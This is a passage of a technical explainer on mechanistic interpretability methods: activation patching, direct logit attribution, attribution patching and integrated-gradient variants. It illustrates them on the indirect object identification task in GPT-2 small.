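# Locating computations in language models by scoring attention heads and MLP blocks, compared with transcoder circuits

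## Heads, MLP blocks and features: what there is to locate

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how neural networks compute their outputs by examining their internal activations and weights as well as their answers. Much of their work on language models begins with locating the parts of a model that produce a given output. For example, when given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model continues with "Mary", and researchers want to know which parts of the model produce that name. One family of methods scores the model's own parts by how much each changes the output. Another first trains a new set of units, called features, and traces the computation through them.

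The apple sentence is an example of a task called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task with a drink in place of the apple, and studied it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The task has stayed in use because a simple rule solves it (choose the name that occurs once) and because even small models do it well. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the version with the apple.

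### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens. Here each word is one token, as is the comma, for a total of fourteen. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, which also encodes the token's position and has 768 entries in GPT-2 small. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of attention heads that run in parallel and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP block. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable continuation.

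Heads and MLP blocks do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of the architecture on this fact. They treat the running vector at each position, the residual stream, as a channel that every component reads from and adds to, and that does no processing of its own. Within a layer the heads read the stream and add their outputs, and then the MLP block reads the result and adds its own. Following this through all the layers gives, for position *t*,

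$$x^{\text{final}}_t = e_t + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} a^{\ell,h}_t + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} m^{\ell}_t$$

where *e* is the embedding, *a* the output of head *h* in layer *ℓ*, and *m* the output of that layer's MLP block. For GPT-2 small the right-hand side has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. At the last token of the apple sentence, the "to", these 157 vectors add up to the one from which the model reads off "Mary". Textbooks usually describe attention differently, joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same calculation as a sum over separate heads.

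The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that the model applies before each component reads the stream and again before the unembedding. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), most of this operation can be folded into neighbouring weights once the input is fixed. Only a single scaling factor remains, which reweights the contributions.

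A more serious limitation is that the terms in the sum depend on one another. A head in layer 9 computes its output from a residual stream that already contains everything the earlier layers wrote, so deleting an early term changes many later ones. The formula gives the components of the final vector, but finding the effect of removing one requires running the model again with that component altered.

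### Heads move information, MLP blocks transform it in place

We know from the architecture alone that at least one attention head must bring information from earlier in the apple sentence to the final "to". The embedding there carries only that token and its position, so a model with no layers could predict only what tends to follow "to" in general. MLP blocks cannot supply the missing context, because each applies the same function at every position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions.

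A head's work has two separable halves. From the residual stream it computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position *t* with the key at every position *s* up to *t*, and a softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions and multiplies the total by an output matrix:

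$$A_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad a_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves from those positions. One can freeze the attention pattern and study what the head writes, or set the values aside and study what produced the pattern.

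Wang and colleagues did both with a group of heads they named name movers, in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero). From the final position, these heads placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To test what the heads output, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position and passed it through a head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name. The name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95% of trials, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So a name mover copies whichever name it attends to, but this doesn't explain why it attends to Mary and not to John.

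Other heads steer the name movers away from John. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the final "to", where it enters the name movers' queries and lowers their attention to John. An S-inhibition head can therefore strongly affect the answer without writing "Mary" into the stream, because it changes where another head attends. The complete circuit Wang and colleagues describe, meaning the set of parts they hold responsible for the behaviour, contains 26 heads.

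It contains no MLP blocks, which the researchers left running throughout. An MLP block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$m_t = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x_t + b_1) + b_2$$

The neurons of an MLP block are the entries in its middle layer, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Barez and colleagues credit MLP blocks with transforming features and retrieving facts. Their role in the apple sentence is harder to describe. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one, which averages 3.56 in the intact model. Knocking out the first MLP block reversed its sign. Knocking out any other single block had little effect, but knocking out the other eleven together lowered the difference to −1.1. Since those blocks are necessary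 as a group, a circuit made only of heads describes the routing but leaves much of the processing unexplained.

### The case against these units

Heads and MLP blocks have a large practical advantage: they already exist in the model, so anyone with the weights can list them. The lists are short. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 234 heads and MLP blocks in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. But they are divisions of the architecture, and nothing in training forces each one to perform a single function. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, does not use them as its units of analysis because units so large play many unrelated roles across the range of text a model handles.

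Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and found only 14 that seemed to specialize in one job, so they estimate that about 90% do at least two different jobs. One head in layer 10 both copies digits from earlier in a text and helps to complete web addresses, and removing it hurt performance on each task more than removing any other head in the layer did. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that if nobody can isolate what a head does, removing it shows that the head is important but not which function it serves.

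Several heads can also share a single piece of work. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of much smaller units to replace attention layers. About a quarter of those units corresponded to work shared among several of the original heads. That proportion depends on how they trained the replacement, so it suggests that sharing is common but doesn't measure how common it is in the original model.

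The usual explanation for such tangles is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. If each feature is rarely active, a network can give every feature its own direction, with a little interference when two are active at once.

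Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect by training a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon. An axis through that pentagon overlaps with several features, so a neuron on that axis responds to several unrelated things. Such a neuron or head is called polysemantic.

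Researchers don't yet know whether superposition explains the polysemantic units in large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. Anyone scoring heads faces the same practical difficulty whatever the cause.

Researchers who want finer units train a dictionary, a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time, and express the model's activations in terms of these features. A transcoder is a dictionary trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, which lets researchers follow a computation from feature to feature. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 300,000 and 30 million features for their two models, and the features reproduce the MLP blocks only approximately. Researchers therefore choose between a few hundred exact components with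 mixed functions and a very large number of approximate ones that are often easier to interpret.

### Where, what and how

Someone who asks which parts of the model produce "Mary" may want one of three things. The first is a place, meaning the components, layers and token positions on which the answer depends. The second is the information that the activations there represent, such as "this name is a repeat". The third is the procedure, the steps by which the model gets from the names in the sentence to the right one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) divide an explanation into a "where" and a "what", and their "what" is the procedure. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has separate tracks for finding the components that matter and for finding the variables that a hidden vector encodes.

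These answers can come years apart, as they did for the apple sentence. By 2022, Wang and colleagues had located the heads that mark the second "John" as a repeat and outlined the procedure. They also knew that much of the signal depended on the position of the first "John" rather than on the name itself. They did not know exactly what the signal encoded, but guessed that it was mostly the distance between the two occurrences.

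In 2024, Kissane and colleagues revisited the question using a dictionary trained on the attention outputs of layer 5, which contains one of the important heads. They removed the dictionary's features one at a time and found three whose removal noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three responded to repeated names, depending on whether the earlier occurrence came before or after the word "and".

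They then checked this without the dictionary, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. When they changed the names and added filler text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. The 2022 paper had found the right location but was wrong in its guess about what was there.

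Methods that score a model's own parts are used to locate where a computation happens. They score nodes, each of which is either a component or a component at one token position. With 156 heads and MLP blocks and fourteen tokens, the apple sentence has 2,184 nodes of the second kind. A node's score measures how much altering the node changes the output. High scores identify the few nodes worth examining more closely, but they don't show what those nodes represent or what procedure they carry out. Méloux and colleagues use the term "where-then-what" for locating nodes first and interpreting them afterward.

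They also found that a behaviour can have more than one location in a network. They trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the logical function XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), then tested every possible subnetwork. Many different subnetworks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single subnetwork often allowed several consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed. GPT-2 is far larger, and its 2,184 nodes have too many subsets to test, so a search that returns one set of heads for "Mary" does not rule out that another set would do as well.

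## Choosing the prompts and the metric, and measuring one node's effect

To score one of the 2,184 nodes in the apple sentence, a researcher replaces its activation with another value, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much the output changes. The replacement value usually comes from running the model on a second, matched prompt, and researchers call this version of the technique activation patching. The score depends on the second prompt, the metric used to measure the output, the replacement value, and which of the two runs receives it.

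### The counterfactual prompt

The clean prompt is the sentence itself, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the counterfactual prompt is the matched one. Both need the same number of tokens so that every position in one run has a partner in the other. They should differ only in what the researcher wants to locate, because activation patching finds only the parts of a model that handle the difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" paired with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses any component that registers that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

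The apple sentence allows several counterfactual prompts. Four of them, adapted from the lists that Heimersheim and Nanda and Mueller and colleagues give for this task, are:

| Counterfactual prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to | John | Which name is right, and where it stands |
| When **John** and **Mary** went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to | John | Which name is right, but not where it stands |
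| When **Alice** and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Alice | Which name is right; the repeated name stays the same |
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Bob** gave an apple to | None | Whether any name repeats |

Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" keeps both candidates in the sentence and reverses the answer, so a node scores highly if it helps the model choose between Mary and John. If "Alice" replaces "Mary" instead, John is the repeated name in both prompts. A head that only marks John as the repeat then produces nearly the same output in both runs and scores near zero, even though the model's answer depends on it. Nodes that carry the identity of the right name score highly. Mueller and colleagues describe the resulting task as choosing the right name over a random one.

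Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they found only one of the three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. When they instead changed the two names in the first clause, nearly every variant of the method found all three. Someone who tried only the first prompt could have concluded that the other two name movers were unimportant.

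Other tasks also require choosing what the counterfactual prompt changes. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses one counterfactual that swaps the correct answer's letter and another that swaps its content, to separate the parts of the model that handle each. Heimersheim and Nanda advise making narrow changes when exploring, and varying everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle when confirming it.

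### The metric

Most researchers working on this task use the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The softmax that turns logits into probabilities divides every token's term by the same total, which cancels when one compares two tokens:

$$z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} = \log p(\text{Mary}) - \log p(\text{John})$$

GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The right name's probability averages only 49%, according to Wang and colleagues, because many other words can follow "to".

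A head that raises the logits of all names equally leaves the logit difference unchanged, but it raises both the probability and the log-probability of "Mary". That head is irrelevant if the question is how the model picks one name over the other. The logit difference is also nearly linear in what the components write to the residual stream, so a head's effect on it barely depends on what the other components have contributed. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Log-probability avoids most of this distortion but stops rising once the token is already much more likely than any other.

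Using probability as the metric can also miss heads that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two of these, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers because they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Zhang and Nanda looked for them by patching clean values into the counterfactual run. In that run the model gave the clean prompt's answer an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. One of the two, head 10 in layer 11, scored −0.022 and did not reach the cut-off of −0.027, but they found it when they used the logit difference as the metric.

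The metric can change which token positions look important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The effects at the last token of the landmark's name added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

The logit difference also has a weakness, because a change in either name's logit can move it. A patch that merely damages the model makes its predictions more uniform, which moves the difference towards zero. In a counterfactual run, where the logit for "John" is much higher than the logit for "Mary", such damage looks like a partial recovery of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two names separately and computing several metrics, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. Where the metrics disagree, they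 trust the logit difference most. They are more wary of accuracy in exploratory work, because a head can contribute a lot without changing the top answer by itself.

When a prompt has more than two candidate answers, a researcher must decide what to compare the correct one with. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They subtracted the average logit of A, B, C and D from the logit of the correct letter. As they intended, this excludes components that raise all four letters equally, but it also hides components that make the model answer with a letter at all. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary would keep those components, along with others that only lower the logits of irrelevant words.

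### Activation patching in numbers

Activation patching takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and records the metric, runs it on the counterfactual prompt and saves the activations, then runs the clean prompt again with one node's activation replaced by its saved counterfactual value. Every later component recomputes its output from the altered residual stream. The node's effect is the change in the metric *m*:

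$$I(n) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{cf}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The formula follows Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. In this invented example, the metric is the logit difference and the counterfactual prompt swaps the second "John" for "Mary":

| Run | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual prompt | −1.0 |
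| Clean prompt with one head patched | 1.8 |

The effect is 1.8 − 3.0 = −1.2. The two unpatched runs are 4.0 apart, so patching this head covers 30% of the gap. Dividing by the gap makes results comparable across prompts where the model's confidence differs.

The percentages for all nodes can add up to far more or far less than 100, so the 30% is not the head's share of the computation. If an early head's signal reaches the output only through a later head, patching either one removes it, and the same drop is counted for both. The total can fall far below 100 when heads duplicate each other.

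A score from a single pair of prompts may reflect something peculiar to those names, so researchers average over many pairs. But the average can hide a node that matters for only a few prompts. Kramár and colleagues found a few nodes with a substantial effect on only one prompt, for instance because they responded to a particular name. Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the average. Measuring every node takes a separate patched run for each one, or 2,184 runs per pair of apple sentences, which is why researchers use the gradient estimates described in the next section.

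### Counterfactual values, zeros and means

A researcher can also measure a node's effect without a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the node's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the node's average over a collection of prompts. Both are simpler than patching, but they disturb all the information in the activation. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the activations encode the language of the sentence, the landmark, and the fact that the sentence concerns a location. Ablating a node makes the answer worse if the answer depends on any of these. Patching the node with its value from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

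Zero is an arbitrary value for a node's output. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may depend on a node's average output as a kind of constant, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. They used mean ablation instead, which removes whatever varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever stays the same. The reference prompts must therefore be chosen as carefully as a counterfactual prompt. Some name repeats in every ordinary sentence of this task, so averaging over those sentences would preserve that information. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, all built from the same template so that each position kept its grammatical role.

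Even a carefully chosen average may be a value that the node never takes on a real prompt, whereas a counterfactual value comes from a real prompt. Zhang and Nanda saw the effect of unrealistic values when they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embedding of the second "John". The name movers normally give more than half of their attention to the right name. This pattern survived a name swap, with the two names exchanging roles, but under noise the heads split their attention almost evenly, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovered the whole gap in logit difference after a name swap but only about half of it after noise. So the noise had broken part of the mechanism that the experiment was meant to locate.

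Using counterfactual values still mixes activations from two different prompts in one run, and that mixture may never occur naturally. Even so, direct comparisons favour them. Mueller and colleagues searched for circuits using different replacement values and measured the distance between each circuit's behaviour and the full model's, where zero is the best score. On the apple-sentence task, the distance for GPT-2 small was 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with mean values. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it was 0.15 and 0.18. However, the benchmark also uses counterfactual values to test the circuits, which gives an advantage to circuits found with them.

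Ablation is still useful for testing whether the model relies on a component at all, including for things that both prompts share. Li and Subramani used counterfactual prompts to find their circuits but zero ablation to test them. Their conclusions held when they repeated the tests with mean ablation.

### Which run to patch

The procedure so far, called noising, puts counterfactual values into the clean run to test whether the node's clean value is necessary for the behaviour. One can also put clean values into the counterfactual run, which is called denoising and tests whether the node's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

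The two directions can give opposite answers about the same head. Suppose that heads A and B both send a signal to a later head, and that the logit difference is 3.0 when the signal gets through and −1.0 when it doesn't. If A and B are redundant, either one is enough. If they are jointly needed, the later head requires both. Patching only head A then gives these invented results:

| | Counterfactual A into the clean run | Clean A into the counterfactual run |
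|---|---|---|
| A and B are redundant | 3.0 → 3.0, no effect | −1.0 → 3.0, effect +4.0 |
| A and B are jointly needed | 3.0 → −1.0, effect −4.0 | −1.0 → −1.0, no effect |

Patching one node at a time in the clean run misses redundant heads, because the unpatched head still supplies the signal. In the counterfactual run, it misses heads that are needed jointly, because restoring one leaves the other wrong. Patching A and B together gives the full effect of 4.0 in all four cases, but testing every pair of nodes takes millions of runs even for the apple sentence.

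*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching for connections twice, once by patching the clean run and once by patching the counterfactual run, and comparing the results. Connections found only in the first search belong to jointly needed inputs, and those found only in the second belong to redundant ones. Connections found in both make separate, additive contributions. In their experiments, redundant connections typically joined backup paths for the same function, while jointly needed ones joined paths with different functions. The sorting works only if the two searches use comparable thresholds. Otherwise the stricter search will miss some additive connections, which will then be misclassified.

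Restoring clean values can also miss earlier steps in a computation. A late node's clean activation already reflects all the clean computation before it, so restoring that node alone can bring back the answer without revealing how the model reached it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, but restoring the head alone does nothing because the word "Peace" is still missing. Patching corrupted values into the clean run identifies both the head and the neuron.

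### Direct effect and total effect

The effect measured so far is the total effect, since every later component can respond to the patch. A node's direct effect is the part that reaches the output through the residual stream without passing through any later component. To measure it, one changes the node while holding all other nodes at their clean values. The rest of the total effect is the indirect effect.

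Researchers can calculate direct effects for all components from a single run. Because the final residual stream at "to" is a sum of 157 vectors, the logit difference is also a sum, apart from a constant, with one term per component:

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot c$$

Here *c* is the component's output at the final position, each *w* is a token's vector in the unembedding matrix, and *σ* is the scale that the final normalisation divides by. This method, called direct logit attribution, gives a component a positive score if its output points towards "Mary" and away from "John". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits each head's term further by the token positions the head reads from. For a name mover, this would show how much of its contribution comes from the position of "Mary".

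The scale *σ* depends on the whole final vector, so changing any component changes it slightly. Researchers usually hold *σ* at its value in the original run. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show that with *σ* fixed, a component's projection equals its direct effect under zero ablation. For a counterfactual replacement, the direct effect is the counterfactual projection minus the clean one. Lieberum and colleagues found that patching a component usually changes the scale very little in Chinchilla, but they warn that zero-ablating components in the last few layers may be an exception, since these contribute most of the final vector's size. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checks the approximation by patching only the direct path from a component to the logits and recomputing the normalisation. The results differed only in magnitude.

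Direct logit attribution cannot measure a node's influence through other components. In the apple sentence, only the 156 heads and MLP blocks at the final "to" write to the vector used to compute the model's answer. The other 2,028 nodes, including the duplicate-token heads at the second "John", have a direct effect of exactly zero. The S-inhibition heads do write at the final position, but they act mainly through the name movers. Ranking nodes by direct effect would therefore find the heads that write "Mary" but miss much of what causes them to write that name.

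Lieberum and colleagues found that head 18 of layer 24 in Chinchilla had a total effect far out of proportion to its direct effect. The head moves information from the text of the correct answer to the final token, where a group of later heads use that information to decide which letter to attend to and copy. The two nodes with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain.

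A node's direct effect can overstate its importance if later nodes erase its output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines heads in a four-layer model that do this by writing in the opposite direction to an earlier head's output, which removes it from the residual stream. The earlier head can get a large positive score and the erasing heads negative scores, even though little of the earlier head's signal remains by the end. Later components may also make up for a missing one, which lowers its total effect, as the section on testing circuits describes.

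The two measures often disagree. McGrath and colleagues compared them for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts and found little correlation except in the late layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. In the last layers the effects were almost entirely direct, because few later components remained through which they could affect the output indirectly.

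## Scoring every node with one backward pass

Activation patching needs one run of the model per node to measure total effects. Attribution patching estimates the total effects of all 2,184 nodes in the apple sentence with two forward passes and one backward pass. A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model, and the backward pass computes how sensitive the metric is to every activation.

The method comes from Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project begun at Anthropic. Nanda recommends using it to generate hypotheses, then checking them with more rigorous experiments. Kramár and colleagues note that researchers had already used similar formulas to prune networks, deleting the parts a network can do without.

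### The estimate

Take one node, such as a head's output at the final "to", and treat the metric in the patched run as a function *f* of that node's activation alone. The exact effect of patching is *f* at the counterfactual activation minus *f* at the clean one. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates *f* by its tangent at the clean activation:

$$f(a_{\text{cf}}) \approx f(a_{\text{clean}}) + (a_{\text{cf}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla f(a_{\text{clean}})$$

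Moving the first term on the right to the other side gives the attribution patching score:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{cf}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m(x_{\text{clean}})}{\partial n}$$

The gradient is a vector with one entry for each entry of the activation, or 768 for a head's output in GPT-2 small. Each entry is the rate at which the metric changes with that part of the activation. Multiplying it by the distance that part moves, and adding up the products, gives the score. Here is an invented head whose output has only two entries:

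| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual activation | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Difference | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Product | −1.2 | −0.1 |

The score is −1.3. If this is the head from the earlier example, whose exact effect was −1.2, the score overstates the size of the effect by 0.1. The estimate would be exact if the metric were linear in the head's output, and it can be badly wrong where the metric curves sharply.

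One backward pass covers every node because backpropagation starts from a single number, the metric, and computes its derivative with respect to each activation while applying the chain rule layer by layer towards the input. Attribution patching keeps these derivatives, which training uses only to work out how to change the weights.

The gradient at a node accounts for every path from that node to the output, including paths through later components, so the score estimates the node's total effect. For example, an S-inhibition head's score includes the effect of redirecting the name movers' attention, which direct logit attribution would miss.

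Each derivative describes a change to one node while the rest of the model starts from the clean run. As Nanda points out, this makes scores additive within a layer. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole sentence is the sum of its scores at the fourteen positions. Scores from different layers don't add up, because the score of a head in layer 7 already includes its effect through a head in layer 8, and adding the two scores would count that effect twice.

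### The procedure and its cost

For each pair of prompts:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save every node's activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, save the activations again and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric and save the gradient at every node.
4. For each node, subtract the clean activation from the counterfactual one and take the dot product with the gradient.

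The last step takes almost no compute compared with the passes. Nanda's version instead estimates the effect of putting clean activations into the counterfactual run, so it takes the gradient on the counterfactual prompt.

The savings depend on how many nodes and prompts there are. In this table, the exact sweep leaves out the two unpatched runs that each pair also needs:

| Nodes | Prompt pairs | Patched runs for an exact sweep | Passes for attribution patching |
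|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 156 components at 14 positions | 1 | 2,184 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 234 components | 1,000 | 234,000 | 3,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 234 components at 15 positions | 1,000 | 3,510,000 | 3,000 |
| Chinchilla 70B, every MLP neuron at 1,024 positions | 1 | 2.7 billion | 3 |

The count for Chinchilla is from Kramár and colleagues. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the three passes of attribution patching are equivalent to about four ordinary runs. Nanda calculates that in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, or about 30,000 times as much compute as attribution patching.

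Nanda concedes that such comparisons are somewhat unfair, because nobody has to patch everything at the finest level. For the apple sentence, one could patch each of the 156 components at all positions at once, then patch only the ten strongest at each position separately. That takes 296 runs instead of 2,184.

An exact sweep is practical when there are few components and few prompts. Scoring GPT-2 small's 156 components on 20 pairs takes 3,120 short runs of a tiny model, so there is little reason to estimate the scores instead. Kramár and colleagues also suggest ordinary activation patching for whole layers, since a model has few of them and the gradient is probably less reliable for such large changes. Estimates become necessary when there are hundreds of prompts, when each position in a larger model is scored separately, or when the nodes are as small as neurons.

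### Scoring connections

A high node score doesn't show which later components the node acts through. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the connections between components instead, a method they call edge attribution patching. A connection runs from an earlier component *u* to a later component *v*. Patching it means changing what *v* reads from *u* while every other component still reads *u*'s clean output. The estimated effect is:

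$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = \big(u(x_{\text{cf}}) - u(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m(x_{\text{clean}})}{\partial v_{\text{in}}}$$

Here the gradient is taken at the input of *v*, which is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. A small change to this input has the same effect whichever component it came from, so all connections into *v* share one gradient. A single backward pass again provides all the gradients needed.

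Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Of these, 31,320 lead into attention heads, whose query, key and value inputs count separately, 1,014 lead into MLP blocks, and 157 lead straight to the output. By the chain rule, the scores of all the connections leaving a node add up to the node's own score. For an S-inhibition head, the connection scores show how much of the total passes through each name mover's queries and how much takes other routes.

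When scoring connections instead of nodes, the compute needed for the dot products is no longer negligible, because their number grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia 2.8B, the dot products take more compute than the activation differences and gradients, even when each MLP block counts as one node. They would take far more if each neuron counted as a node.

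Syed and colleagues build a circuit by keeping the connections with the largest absolute scores. This can keep a connection into a node that has no kept path to the output, which makes the connection useless. To avoid this, Hanna and colleagues start from the output and repeatedly add the strongest connection into a node already in the circuit.

### Averaging the gradient between the two prompts

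The gradient at the clean activation can be close to zero even if the metric changes a great deal on the way to the counterfactual activation. Hanna and colleagues address this by borrowing a technique called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. They apply it to connections and call the result edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. For a node, the same idea gives:

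$$\hat{I}_{\text{IG}}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{cf}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big) \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\right|_{\,e_{\text{cf}} + \frac{j}{k}(e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{cf}})}$$

where *e* stands for the embeddings of a whole prompt and *k* for the number of steps. Suppose the counterfactual prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary". Then only the embedding of the tenth token differs between the two prompts. With five steps, the model first reads a tenth embedding that is 20% "John" and 80% "Mary", then one that is 40% "John", and so on up to the clean prompt. No real token has these intermediate embeddings, but the model can still process them. With a single step, the formula reduces to ordinary attribution patching.

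Five steps take six forward and five backward passes, counting the counterfactual run. Hanna and colleagues found that three steps were nearly always enough, although earlier work on scoring a network's inputs had recommended 20 to 300. They suggest that fewer steps are enough because their two prompts produce similar activations, whereas earlier work often compared a photograph with a black image. Averaging only the gradients at the two ends takes two forward and two backward passes, and it did about as well as five steps on five of their six tasks.

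Integrated gradients can also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a metric, which ordinary attribution patching cannot. The divergence measures how far the patched model's whole output distribution is from the clean model's, so it doesn't require choosing a right answer and a rival. In the clean run the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and ordinary attribution patching gives every node a score of zero. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by taking gradients on the blended prompts, where they are generally not zero.

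Another version blends activations instead of prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and moves a node's own activation from its counterfactual value to its clean one in ten steps. For a single node, the fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that the score averaged over these steps approaches the exact patching effect as the steps get finer. Blending prompts doesn't guarantee this, because it shifts every node at once.

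However, blending an early node's activation changes the activations of all later nodes. Only nodes that the model computes in parallel, such as the heads of one layer, can share a set of runs, so the number of runs grows with the depth of the model.

### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a multiplier from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's output. That method starts with the value of the metric and passes it back through the network. At each layer, it divides the value among the activations that contributed, using rules meant to conserve the total.

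Ordinary gradients don't conserve it. If each activation's share is its value times its gradient, two common operations go wrong:

- Doubling a vector doesn't change the result of layer normalisation. The gradient along the vector is therefore zero, and the shares add up to nothing.
- When a model multiplies two activations *x* and *g*, each gets a share of *xg*, and the total doubles.

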